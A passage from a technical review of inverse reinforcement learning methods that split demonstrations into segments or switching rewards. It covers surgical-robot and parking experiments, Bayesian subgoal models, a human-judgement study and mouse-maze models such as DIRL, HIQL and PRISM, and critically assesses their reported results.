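Ordinary Q-learning was slow on both tasks because it had to reach the goal by chance before it could learn anything. Windowed SWIRL learned faster than both Q-learning and learning with a single quadratic reward from IRL. Starting Q-learning with values from the demonstrations hardly helped, because experts seldom make mistakes, so the demonstrations did not show which actions to avoid. With only five demonstrations, windowed SWIRL came within 20% of its maximum reward on both tasks. Behavioural cloning needed more than ten times as many demonstrations to perform comparably, although it needed no practice.

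The segments seem to have contributed more to this success than the inferred rewards did. Krishnan and colleagues compared HIRL with a version that used the same segments but simply rewarded the car for getting closer to the next region, with no IRL. These were the best success rates at any point during learning:

| Method | Car observes its speed | Speed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the original reward | 0.91 | 0.31 |
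| IRL with one reward | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Segments with distance rewards | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| HIRL | 0.97 | 0.96 |

HIRL may still have learned faster than the version without IRL, but the published figures for learning speed are hard to rely on. Two of the methods have exactly the same figures for parking as for the two-goal grid, which looks like a copying error.

Segmentation can also slow learning down. In a maze with only one route to the exit, a single IRL reward already revealed the route, and adding HIRL's segments made learning 60% slower.

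### When the car handles differently

To test whether the rewards would still work if the environment changed, the team altered the car so that turning right also made it accelerate. They gave each method 100 demonstrations with the original car, then 500 practice runs with the altered one. Behavioural cloning, which had parked the original car 95% of the time, never parked the altered one because it drove into one of the obstacles.

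With the altered car, the success rate of windowed SWIRL's covariance version fell by 16%, and that of the version with maximum entropy IRL fell less. Q-learning did about as well with either car because it used nothing from the demonstrations. The result supports the old argument that a reward remains useful after a change that makes copied behaviour fail. But the comparison with behavioural cloning is uneven, because windowed SWIRL could use its 500 runs to learn how the altered car handled, while behavioural cloning doesn't learn from practice.

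The acrobot test varied the length of the second link. Cloning failed as soon as the length changed, but windowed SWIRL kept working until the change became large. The team suggests that a much longer link might need different segments, or might make one of the learned regions unreachable.

A new obstacle on top of a transition region would cause the same failure. The robot might be able to complete the task by another route, but the progress index can't rise until the robot enters the blocked region. The team notes that tracking which regions the robot reaches can at least detect this.

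### Parking without a speedometer

In another test, the policy received the car's position and angle but not its speed. Halfway through the manoeuvre, those inputs don't show whether the car is still pulling up or already reversing, and the two stages call for different actions. The progress index identifies the stage. After 250,000 steps of practice, windowed SWIRL with maximum entropy IRL parked the car 95% of the time. Q-learning succeeded less than 10% of the time, and single-reward IRL and behavioural cloning both had a success rate of zero. HIRL had reached 86% in its own version of this test.

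The other methods had no memory, so they had little chance of succeeding. A baseline that remembered the car's previous position could have calculated its speed, but this test did not include one. In HIRL's two-room test, where the agent had to fetch a reward and return, a method with a short memory of recent states solved the task, and HIRL learned about as fast. HIRL's advantage was that nobody had to decide beforehand how much the agent should remember.

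### Tensioning surgical gauze

The team then moved to the da Vinci, a surgical robot that a surgeon normally operates by remote control. In the first task, clips held a sheet of gauze at its two far corners, and the robot had to grasp the loose part, lift it and pull the sheet flat. The robot's state consisted of the position and orientation of its tool, the load on its wrist, and a measure of the gauze's flatness, computed from camera images of coloured markers on it.

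A person gave 15 demonstrations by keyboard, averaging 48 actions each. Windowed SWIRL divided them into four segments, and no single measurement would have been enough to find all four. The segments correspond to reaching for the gauze, grasping it, lifting it and straightening it.

The score adds up how uneven the gauze was over the whole task, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Method | Demonstrations | Practice runs | Score |
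|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 | 100 | −8,210 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15 | 0 | −7,591 |
| Behavioural cloning for each segment | 15 | 0 | −3,516 |
| Windowed SWIRL | 15 | 100 | −3,110 |

With reinforcement learning alone, the robot never grasped the gauze. With behavioural cloning, it reached the gauze but failed to grasp it. When the team applied behavioural cloning to each segment separately, the robot completed the task, and practice with the local rewards then improved its score.

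The abstract of the 2019 article gives this last improvement as 36%, but the scores in the text differ by only 12%. A 36% gain would have required a score of about −2,250. Dividing the demonstrations produced 91% of the total improvement over ordinary cloning, before the robot used any inferred reward.

The local rewards were also not enough by themselves. Without the cloned starting policy, the robot completed only the first two of the four steps, and the team concludes that initialization is crucial in real tasks. The gauze experiment therefore provides good evidence that the segments were useful, but little evidence about whether the rewards matched what the person was trying to do.

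### Cutting along a line

The rewards play a more convincing role in the second surgical task, in which the robot had to move to the start of a line marked on gauze and then cut along it. A person demonstrated this five times by guiding the robot's tool along straight lines without cutting. The state consisted of the tool's x and y position and its distance from the line in the camera image.

Windowed SWIRL found two segments. In the first, the reward favoured getting close to the starting point in all three features. In the second, it put most of its weight on the distance from the line. The covariance method produces this pattern because x and y vary widely as the tool moves along the line, while its distance from the line hardly changes. The small weights on x and y still matter, because a robot rewarded only for staying close to the line could stop anywhere on it.

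A reward for staying near the line should also work on curves, which the person never demonstrated. The team tested this after 25 practice episodes. Behavioural cloning couldn't do the whole task, so they measured its errors on each step separately. Errors are in centimetres, and a dash means the team gave no figure.

| Radius of curve | Cloning: starting position | Cloning: following the line | Windowed SWIRL: starting position | Windowed SWIRL: following the line |
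|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 4.0 cm | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 cm | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 cm | 0.86 | 3.03 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 cm | 1.43 | – | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 cm | – | – | 0.87 | 1.45 |
| 1.5 cm | – | – | 1.12 | 2.44 |

The methods were about equally accurate on straight lines. On curves, cloning's error in following the line exceeded the team's 1 cm limit at a radius of 3.5 cm, while windowed SWIRL's exceeded it at 2 cm. The robot succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with real cutting on straight and curved lines. Two failures came from imprecise positioning or tracking, and two occurred when the gauze deformed during the cut.

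These rewards are easier to read as aims than those from the parking task. They amount to "go to the start, then stay on the line", which is what the person was doing, and the curves show that the robot had learned more than a fixed path. But this result depended heavily on the choice of features. Someone had already decided to measure distance from the line and written a program to do it. With only x and y in the state, the same method would have learned to head for the place where the demonstrated lines ended.

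The team expects windowed SWIRL to have difficulty with images as states, partly because the dynamics become hard to estimate. The quadratic reward is another obstacle because its matrix C would have too many entries to determine from a few short demonstrations. C has 36 separate entries with the eight features of the gauze task, but would have about 50 million if the state were a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. The team suggests combining pre-trained image features with the covariance method. Later researchers have trained neural networks to produce stage-by-stage rewards from video.

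## 2016 to 2019: Coherent subgoals, local constraints and human judgements

Windowed SWIRL keeps the steps of a segment together by cutting the recording before it infers any rewards. Šošić and colleagues also wanted coherent groups but, like BNIRL, inferred groups and subgoals jointly. Their method, distance-dependent BNIRL (ddBNIRL), changes the prior over groups and the Boltzmann policy, which caused most of BNIRL's problems.

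### Links between neighbours

ddBNIRL replaces BNIRL's Chinese restaurant process (CRP) with a variant called the distance-dependent CRP, in which nothing joins a group directly. Each item, which can be a step or a state, links to one other item or to itself:

P(i → j) ∝ f(dᵢⱼ) for another item j, and P(i → i) ∝ ν

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j, f is a function that decreases with distance, and ν is a number the user sets. Items connected by a chain of links form a group and share a subgoal.

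Suppose there are three consecutive steps, with f = 1 for adjacent steps, f = 0.1 for steps two apart, and ν = 1. The probability that steps 1 and 2 form a group and step 3 stands alone is 0.23. The probability that steps 1 and 3 form a group and step 2 stands alone is 0.016. Under the ordinary CRP, these two partitions are equally likely. An unusual step in the middle of a segment therefore needs much stronger evidence to get its own subgoal.

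The Gibbs sampler redraws one link at a time. Removing a link may split a group in two, and adding one may merge two groups. If a link would merge groups A and B, the sampler multiplies its prior weight by

L(A and B together) / (L(A) × L(B))

where L is the probability of a group's actions, averaged over all the candidate subgoals. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates. The actions in A have probability 0.2 under the first and 0.02 under the second, and those in B have probability 0.1 and 0.01. The ratio is 0.0101/(0.11 × 0.055), or 1.67, so the evidence favours a merger. If B's two probabilities were the other way round, the ratio would be 0.33. Since one new link can move a whole group, this sampler explores the possible partitions much faster than BNIRL's, which moves one step at a time.

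### A common scale for actions

To reduce BNIRL's bias towards corners and nearby subgoals, Šošić and colleagues rescale the action values in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1:

P(a|s,g) ∝ exp(β Q•(s,a)), where Q•(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

with the minimum and maximum taken over the actions in state s. If β is the natural logarithm of 10, the best action is always ten times as likely as the worst, whether the subgoal is two steps away or twenty. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing. The user still has to decide how careful the demonstrator was, but a given β now means the same thing in every problem.

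Distant subgoals also become plausible under the rescaled model. In a grid with several corridors, it gave high probability to every cell in three of them, because a subgoal in any of those cells would explain the recorded path equally well. This result reflects the evidence more fairly than a single answer would.

The rescaling discards some information. People take more care over a choice that matters than over one that makes almost no difference, but the new formula treats the two alike. If one route is a second shorter than another, the model predicts that the agent will choose it as reliably as if it were an hour shorter.

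### Dividing the map or the time line

One version of ddBNIRL links the states of the agent's world, dividing them into regions that each have a subgoal. This is close to what Ng and Russell asked for in 2000. The other version links the recorded steps, using the time between two steps as their distance.

The state version needs a distance between states. States can be positions in a game or settings of a machine as well as places on a map, so physical distance won't always work. Šošić and colleagues therefore use the expected number of moves from one state to the other under the best policy for getting there. This distance can be short in one direction and long in the other, as it is between two points on a one-way street. It takes little computation because the method already has a policy for each candidate subgoal.

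The crossroads trip calls for the time version, because the state version allows the junction only one subgoal.

The state version can represent a loop that never crosses itself because the agent always heads the same way in each part of the loop, even though no single reward based on location explains the whole path. Šošić and colleagues argue that this version can reproduce any policy that is optimal for a fixed reward, in the extreme case by giving every state its own subgoal. But a list of subgoals that long is effectively a table of the agent's actions and shouldn't be read as a list of its aims.

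An agent might act differently on returning to the same state because its aims have changed or because it is acting on information that the recorded state leaves out. The agent at the crossroads, for example, could be following one fixed plan from a shopping list. An observer who can't see the list has to use the time version in either case, and the output will look the same. An observer who knows about the list can add the agent's progress through it to the state and use the state version.

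Both versions make it hard for distant items to share a group, which is a drawback if a driver reaches the same airport from opposite sides of town. Adding a small constant to f keeps links between distant items possible, so both routes can share one subgoal.

### Predicting what the agent does elsewhere

Unlike BNIRL, the state version of ddBNIRL uses an agent's location to predict its action in an unvisited state. Unvisited states also have links, so each one belongs to a group in every sample. The method averages the policies for those groups' subgoals over many samples. Suppose an unvisited cell's group has the bakery as its subgoal in 70% of the samples and the school in the other 30%. If an agent heading to the bakery goes north with probability 0.1 and one heading to the school does so with probability 0.8, the predicted probability of going north is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

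The time version produces a separate policy for each phase of the demonstration, so predicting an action also requires knowing which phase the agent is in.

Šošić and colleagues tested the state version on randomly generated decision processes with 100 states and ten actions. They assigned random rewards to some states, then generated ten-step demonstrations in which the expert took the best action 90% of the time. They gave the learning methods only the states from these demonstrations, and scored each method by its loss in value under the true reward.

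When few states had rewards, ddBNIRL and BNIRL both did much better than maximum entropy IRL, Abbeel and Ng's method, and a method that learns a policy without inferring any reward. With rewards in many states, BNIRL did much worse, while ddBNIRL still beat all the others. An extended BNIRL, which after sampling gave each state the subgoal of the nearest demonstrated step, also did much worse than ddBNIRL. So it helps to use the distances while inferring the groups, not just afterwards.

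In the simulation with dense rewards, the expert had a single reward spread over many states, yet a model made of subgoals predicted its behaviour best. Accurate predictions from a subgoal model are therefore weak evidence that an agent has subgoals.

The spread of predictions can also show where more data would help. In another test on random decision processes, averaged over 200 runs, the expert supplied an action in the state where ddBNIRL's prediction was least certain. ddBNIRL learned faster this way than from randomly chosen states.

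### Drawing with a robot arm

To test the method on real movements, Šošić and colleagues used sensor recordings from a KUKA robot arm that a person guided by hand. They kept only the x and y position of the arm's tip, sampled five times a second, and divided the plane into small squares. They assumed that the tip moved in one of eight compass directions with the same random errors as in their grid world, which is a crude description of how a robot arm moves.

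In one task, the person visited several markers and returned to the start. The state version used four recordings on a grid of 432 squares to find regions that matched the stages of the cycle. Its predictions were uncertain in the middle of the loop, where the arm had never been.

Šošić and colleagues then ran the time version and BNIRL on eight recordings, some with many overlapping strokes that only the timing could separate. They had divided the recordings by hand and took the end of each segment as its true subgoal. The error at each moment was the distance between this point and the inferred subgoal. The time version reduced the error by more than 70% on average compared with BNIRL, and its median error in most recordings was about one centimetre, the width of a square.

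That is a large improvement, but the comparison changes both the prior and the policy model, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The errors were largest near the transitions between strokes, which the median doesn't reflect. Šošić and colleagues attribute these errors to the hand labels, which are somewhat subjective at those points. The test is good evidence that the method finds where each stroke was going, but weaker evidence that it finds when the person moved on to the next one.

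ddBNIRL still needs discrete states and actions. Its authors suggest that Michini's approximations for continuous robots would carry over, since both methods need the same action values.

### Goals with rules attached

Even with better grouping, a subgoal can specify that a waiter carrying a tray should reach a table, but not that the tray should stay level on the way. Park and colleagues added such requirements in constraint-based Bayesian nonparametric IRL (CBN-IRL), which gives each group of steps a subgoal and a set of constraints that apply only within that group. It learns both from a single demonstration.

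A constraint limits a feature of the state to a narrow range. If fₖ(s) is the value of feature k in state s, and f̂ₖ is its average over the steps in the group, the constraint is

|fₖ(s) − f̂ₖ| ≤ ζ

The number ζ sets the width of the range. If the tray tilts by two degrees on average and ζ is three degrees, the constraint allows any tilt up to five degrees. Park and colleagues chose ζ by trial and error, looking for values that reproduced the demonstrations well.

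An active constraint removes every transition into a state that violates it. The method then computes each subgoal's action values using only the remaining transitions, and uses these values in the usual Boltzmann policy. The sampler works as in BNIRL, except that it draws a subgoal and a constraint together for each group. It searches for the labels z and the subgoal-constraint pairs θ that maximize P(θ, z | O), where O is the demonstration.

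A constraint raises this probability when it rules out a better route that the demonstrator ignored. If someone walks around a pond at a constant distance from the edge, a model with only a subgoal on the far side makes much of the path look like a mistake. With an added constraint on the distance from the water, the same path becomes the shortest one allowed.

To carry out the task somewhere new, a planner takes the subgoals in turn and finds a smooth path s₁, …, s_l to each subgoal g:

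minimize Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖², subject to s₁ = the present state, s_l = g, and every active constraint

The sum favours a direct path with evenly spaced points. A solution must satisfy every constraint, so the length of the path is not traded off against them.

Testing every combination of constraints would take too long, so CBN-IRL discards any feature that is never steady during the demonstration, then applies either all the remaining constraints to each group or none. This makes the learned constraints harder to interpret, because the model can't separate a constraint that matters from one that held by coincidence. Suppose the waiter keeps the tray level and also happens to hum at a constant pitch. If both are features, the model can't require a level tray without also requiring a constant pitch.

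### A clamp on a bent pipe

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to bring a clamp to the open end of a pipe and slide it along the pipe without touching the sides. The clamp could move freely on its way to the pipe, but then had to stay centred on and aligned with it. The features included the clamp's progress along the pipe, its distance from the centre line, its angle to the pipe, and whether the two collided.

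The space of positions and angles was too large for a grid, so Park and colleagues built a graph of randomly sampled poses, with extra samples near the pipe. They trained each method on one demonstration with a straight pipe, then tested it on four pipes from 100 random starting poses per pipe. They used the same kind of path planner throughout. The table gives the number of successes.

| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
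|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBN-IRL with 2 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| CBN-IRL with 8 subgoals | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

BNIRL failed on every new shape, even with a setting that gave it 16 or 17 subgoals (the paper reports both figures). A sequence of subgoals can trace one curve but doesn't fit a pipe with a different curve, whereas the constraint "stay in line with the pipe" applies to any pipe.

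A simpler two-dimensional test led to the same conclusion. An agent saw one demonstration of a path through a winding passage, then had to get through 1,000 other randomly shaped passages. CBN-IRL stayed closer to the desired paths than BNIRL did with either 2 or 16 subgoals. The constraints also transferred to a real robot arm, which slid a clamp along a pipe with several bends and put a screwdriver into a hole after training on simpler simulated versions of both tasks.

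None of the methods compared with CBN-IRL learned constraints, so the results show that constraints help but not that CBN-IRL is the best way to find them. The constraints had to be *local* because the clamp started at a random angle, and a rule that it must always line up with the pipe would have ruled out most starting poses.

Much of this success is due to the choice of features, as it was when windowed SWIRL learned to cut along curves. Here, the clamp's angle was measured relative to the pipe rather than the room. The alignment constraint is also weak evidence of what the demonstrator wanted, because anyone who slides a close-fitting clamp along a pipe has to keep it aligned.

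Even when a demonstrator chooses to avoid something, a constraint is only one way to describe the choice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with a penalty. Suppose the shortest path to a goal earns 10 and the next shortest earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the second. A ban on some state along the shortest path explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering that state, which reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. If the second path's reward drops to 8 in a new environment, an agent that learned the ban still takes that path, while an agent that learned the penalty switches to the first. The original demonstrations can't show which path the demonstrator would take.

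The forbidden states are also uncertain because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many different sets of them can explain the same path. Most methods in their survey assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraints. CBN-IRL infers both from one demonstration, which allows even more explanations.

### What observers infer

In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) asked whether a Bayesian model infers the same subgoals as people do when they watch someone act. They started from *inverse planning*, a psychological theory that Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe set out in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. According to this theory, we understand other people's actions by assuming that they plan fairly rationally, then working back to the goals that would have led to those actions.

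The warehouse was a grid with nine items in three rows, and it had three delivery points. Each job had one or two lists of items. On every trip, the worker followed one list and collected at most one item from each row before going to the delivery point. The worker could also pick up extra items if this added no steps, so passing an item did not prove that it was on the list.

The 29 participants, recruited online in the United States, first learned the rules by doing an example job. They then saw 22 jobs with eight paths each, and for each job they said how many lists there were and which items were on them.

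In the model, a list is a sequence of subgoals. Each move reduces the worker's reward by 2, and reaching the delivery point with everything on the list adds 100. The worker follows a Boltzmann policy on each leg. A path that misses any item on a list has probability zero under that list. The model sorts whole paths into groups with a CRP, as Choi and Kim did, but each group has a list instead of a reward function. The concentration was only 0.015, so the expected number of lists for eight paths is about 1.04 under the prior, and adding a second list requires good evidence.

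Nakahashi and colleagues compared the share of participants who chose each list with the probability the model assigned to that list. They did the same for three simpler models.

| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | Groups paths that may share a list | 0.973 |
| Independent | Uses the same planning model, but treats each path separately | 0.644 |
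| Copy | Assumes that every item on a path was on the list | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Counts how many paths include the list's items | 0.267 |

In one job that shows why the simpler models failed, every path went through item 5 and also passed other items. People and the Bayesian model both inferred that the list contained only item 5, because the workers kept making detours to reach it. The simpler models inferred more lists than were needed to explain the paths.

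In another job, the lists were item 1 alone and item 3 alone, and every path was a shortest route to the delivery point. Although no detours revealed the items, people and the model found both lists by judging which items came up too often to be a coincidence. For example, if an item lies on half of the shortest routes, one path through it is weak evidence, but the chance that eight paths all pass it by accident is 1 in 256.

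The task made a correlation as high as 0.973 easier to reach, because most of the 63 possible lists for each job were clearly wrong and rejecting them raised a model's score. The same was true for the rival models, so the large gap between 0.973 and 0.644 is more informative. It suggests that people pool the evidence from several paths rather than interpret each one separately.

The participants also knew that the workers had lists and avoided unnecessary steps, which the model assumes too. Their agreement with the model shows that people who share its assumptions weigh the evidence much as it does, but not that the assumptions are true of a given worker or what that worker intended. In the experiment, the researchers knew the right answers because they had written the lists. If a real worker walked past item 5 every time to avoid a wet floor, both the participants and the model would wrongly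 infer that item 5 was on the list.

Human labels have the same limitation when researchers treat them as ground truth, as in the robot arm test. A method that matches them has learned to interpret behaviour as an observer would. This is useful for a robot that has to explain what it sees to people, but the observer and the demonstrator may disagree.

### A helper in the warehouse

In a second experiment, Nakahashi and colleagues tested whether the inferred lists were useful. They simulated a Worker, which followed a list, and a Helper, which could fetch one item from the third row. After studying some of the Worker's earlier paths, the Helper watched the start of a new trip and estimated the probability that each item was on the current list. Once an item's probability passed a threshold, the Helper announced the item and went to get it, and the Worker planned a new route without that item.

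Each completed delivery scored 100 points minus 2 for every action the Worker took. The researchers tested each set of inferred lists on 99 trips and repeated the whole procedure five times with new paths.

With the Bayesian model, the Helper did almost as well as one that knew the lists, after seeing only a few paths. It generally beat Helpers with the three simpler models. Its results were also steady once it had seen more than two paths, while theirs varied a lot depending on which paths they had seen. This matters because a helper that often fetches the wrong thing may be worse than no helper at all.

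The simulated Worker always took the best route for its list and never changed lists on the way, so the Helper's task was easier than it would be with a person.

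## 2022 to 2026: Rewards that drift or switch in mouse mazes and robot recordings

Between 2022 and 2026, three research groups published four models of how an animal's reward changes during a trip. A thirsty animal, for example, stops looking for water once it has drunk, whereas the simulated warehouse worker kept to one list for the whole trip.

In dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), the reward drifts smoothly. In hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), it switches between functions at random moments. In history-dependent SWIRL, the chance of a switch depends on the animal's location, and the reward depends on the animal's recent history. In the probabilistic recurrent intention switching model (PRISM), a neural network estimates the active reward from the path so far. All four models were tested on recordings of the same mice.

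### Ten thirsty mice in the dark

The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The maze is a branching tree of corridors with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes. A port at one dead end gives a drop of water when a mouse pokes it, then nothing for 90 seconds. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day, while ten others had food and water in their cage and got none in the maze. Each mouse could move freely between its cage and the maze for seven hours in the dark. The direct route to the port takes six correct turns, and the thirsty mice could navigate it efficiently after about ten drinks.

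Rosenberg and colleagues classified a mouse as going to drink if it was on a direct path to the port, as leaving if it was on a direct path to the exit, and as exploring otherwise. By this rule, the thirsty mice explored for 84% of their time in the maze, and they usually went on exploring after a drink.

They also predicted the mice's turns without using rewards. Their best models counted how often each turn followed each recent sequence of nodes, with sequences averaging about four nodes. A blind guess among three directions leaves 1.59 bits of uncertainty at a junction, and the counts reduced this to 1.22 bits for exploring thirsty mice. None of the four reward models has a published comparison with this baseline.

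### Goal maps with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, build the reward from a few goal maps. Each map assigns a fixed amount of reward to every node, and its weight changes over time:

r_t(s) = Σₖ α_k,t × u_k(s)

Here u_k(s) is the reward that map k assigns to node s, and α_k,t is the map's weight at time t. Each weight equals its previous value plus a random change with variance σ², so a small σ makes the reward drift slowly. For a 20-step trip, two maps and their weights take 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers, compared with 127 × 20 = 2,540 for a separate reward at every node and time step.

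DIRL starts with random maps and weights and improves them by gradient ascent, holding one fixed while it adjusts the other. Each time step has its own reward, so DIRL computes a separate set of action values for each step, as if that step's reward would last forever. Fitting about 4,000 decisions took 20 minutes on a laptop.

The weights depend only on the time since the start of a trip, so all the trips must share one set of curves. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to pick out similar trips, which left 200 trips by thirsty mice. From these, DIRL recovered one map with its reward at the water port and another with its reward at the exit to the cage. The port was more rewarding at first, but the exit became more rewarding after about six seconds. A third map repeated the water map.

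For the mice that weren't thirsty, the method used 207 trips and found a home map and an "explore" map. The explore map rewarded many nodes, especially one near the entrance, but made the entrance itself very unrewarding, so a mouse following it would want to leave home and go into the maze.

The curves could be smooth even if every mouse changed its aims abruptly. Suppose each mouse switches abruptly from water to home when it drinks, but some drink after four seconds and others after eight. At six seconds only some have switched, so a curve shared by all of them has to fall gradually.

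The two explanations predict different behaviour at that moment. If both places are equally rewarding, a mouse next to the port should tend to stay near it because home is further away, whereas a mouse that has switched should set off for home.

### A memoryless chain

Zhu and colleagues model the switch directly. In HIQL, the mouse has one intention at a time, and a table gives the probability of moving from intention i to intention j:

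P(z_t = j | z_t−1 = i) = Λ_ij

HIQL uses the same kind of table of switching probabilities as Surana and Srivastava's switched decision processes, but it fixes the number of intentions, K, and replaces sampling with EM. The chance of switching doesn't depend on the mouse's location or how long it has had its current intention. Baum-Welch computes the intention probabilities in about n × K² calculations for n steps. HIQL then refits the table and the rewards.

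It fits the rewards by working backwards from how often the mouse takes each action, a method called inverse action-value iteration. Under a Boltzmann policy with α = 1, the difference between two action values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)

Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20%. The left turn must be worth ln 4, or 1.39, more than the right turn. If the right branch leads to places worth 1 more after discounting, the immediate reward for turning left must be 2.39 higher. Repeating this for every pair of actions gives a set of linear equations for each state. The values of the next states also depend on the rewards, so the algorithm sweeps through the states repeatedly until its estimates stop changing.

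This is much faster than searching for a reward, but it also fits any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. Setting each action value to the logarithm of that action's probability produces a reward that reproduces the behaviour exactly. Each intention in HIQL is therefore as flexible as a table of how often the mouse takes each action at each node. DIRL is less flexible because its reward depends only on the node.

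HIQL predicted held-out trips through the maze much better than DIRL did, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that animals' intentions may change in steps, not smoothly. But the two methods differ in their rewards and how they fit them, as well as in how they switch. On a simulated grid, HIQL predicted better even when each method had only one intention and neither could represent a change. For the maze, Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each parameter, to check whether extra parameters explained the result. HIQL still scored better with two or more intentions. The extra parameters were evidently useful, but the test doesn't show that abrupt switching was the reason.

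The results of the grid experiment were also more mixed than the paper suggests. The simulated agent, which was designed to switch abruptly between policies, headed for a far corner and sometimes gave up and went home. With one setting of σ, DIRL had a lower error than HIQL for the "goal" policy (2.97 against 5.58), although Zhu and colleagues credit HIQL with the best recovery of both policies. The error measures how far the learned policy's value was from that of the agent's own policy, under the true reward. DIRL recovered the "abandon" policy poorly, and HIQL estimated the timing of the switches better.

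In the maze, HIQL used the same 200 trips as DIRL. BIC favoured two intentions, which Zhu and colleagues named "thirsty" and "tired". The thirsty policy goes straight to the port, and the tired one goes to the entrance and stays there. Nobody measured fatigue, however, and tired mice would be expected to rest before re-entering the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues found instead that mice were most likely to re-enter immediately after returning to their cage, and that this rate fell by a factor of four over the next minute.

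Zhu and colleagues fitted each HIQL model from ten starting points and kept the fit that scored best on the test trips, so the reported scores are somewhat too high.

They also applied HIQL to nine mice choosing between two water spouts. Only one spout worked at a time, and the experimenters switched to the other once a mouse had learned which one worked. The state was the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations. HIQL found three intentions. Under "exploitation", the mouse stayed after a win and switched after a loss, and it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 74% overall. Under "disengaged", it chose at random after a loss, and under "exploration", it switched sides regardless of the outcome. The mouse presumably wanted water throughout, so these "intentions" are closer to strategies than to aims.

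### Location and a short memory

HIQL can't represent a rule such as "go home after reaching the water". In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues let the switching probability depend on the present node, as Nguyen and colleagues had done in 2015. They also let the reward depend on the last L nodes:

P(z_t+1 | z_t, s_t) and r_z(s_t, s_t−1, …, s_t−L+1, a)

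A port that dispenses once per visit requires a reward function of this kind, because arriving there is rewarded but staying is not. With L = 2, the function can assign different values to arriving and staying.

The EM loop is much the same as in Nguyen and colleagues' model. History-dependent SWIRL treats each possible history as a separate state so that it can use ordinary planning. Two nodes of history turn 127 states into 127² = 16,129, and three turn them into about two million.

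Most of these histories are impossible, though, because at each step a mouse either stays at its node or moves to a neighbouring one. A tree of 127 nodes has 126 links, so at most 127 + 2 × 126 = 379 pairs of consecutive nodes can occur. A program that stored only those pairs would avoid nearly all the growth. Ke and colleagues report that fitting the model with L = 2 took 15 to 30 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, while one run with L = 4 took two to three hours.

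They tested the two additions by turning each off in turn, which is a fairer comparison than the one between HIQL and DIRL. In a simulated grid with a port that gave one reward per visit, only the full model recovered the rewards accurately. Only the versions with location-dependent switching reliably labelled the steps.

For the maze, Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, without selecting similar trips, and fitted the model to 80% of them. Both additions improved predictions on the rest. Fitting the full model produced three rewards, which they called water, home and explore. The mice visited the water port near the end of water segments, and home segments usually ended at or near the central junction that leads to the exit. Without both additions, the model switched rapidly between rewards and produced water segments in which the mouse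 never visited the port.

History mainly affected the explore reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, this reward was 0.7 for reaching the water port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. The name "explore" fits only loosely, because a mouse in that mode still had a good reason to visit the water.

Two nodes of memory also can't represent a 90-second wait. The model represents a mouse that returns to the port after ten seconds the same way as one that returns after two minutes, although only the second can get a drink. Real mice often came back too soon to get one. Longer histories improved the predictions further but hardly changed the segments.

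### A comparison with dopamine

Ke and colleagues also used 159 recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena. Software had coded the behaviour as a series of movement types, such as walking, sniffing and grooming. The model's state was the present movement and its action was the next one. Letting the reward depend on history made the predictions worse, and they concluded that the behaviour had no such long-term dependence. But they had merged repeated movements into single steps, so the time between steps varied. They suggest that this hid the effect of history. If so, the test can't show whether the reward depends on history.

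The recordings include dopamine levels in part of each mouse's brain. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that carries reward-related signals, so these levels provide a check on the inferred rewards that doesn't rely on the mouse's behaviour. With five intentions, the correlation between inferred reward and average dopamine ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, and even the highest value accounts for only 23% of the variation. The rewards for some intentions seem to capture part of the dopamine signal, while others are almost unrelated to it. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a range of possible rewards for each situation instead of a single number, reports a correlation of about 0.3 on recordings from the same experiment.

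### A recurrent network

Wenyuan Sheng, Hao Zhu and Joschka Boedecker wanted to use more of the history without multiplying the states. In their *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), a recurrent neural network reads the record one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. At step i, the network gives each intention k a weight f_k(i), and the weights add up to 1. PRISM combines them with the Boltzmann policy π_k for each reward:

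P(zᵢ = k | record) = f_k(i) π_k(aᵢ|sᵢ) / Σⱼ f_j(i) π_j(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Suppose the network gives weights of 0.7 to water and 0.3 to home, and the mouse makes a turn that has probability 0.1 under the water reward and 0.8 under the home reward. The products are 0.07 and 0.24, so the probability of the home intention is 0.24/0.31, or 77%.

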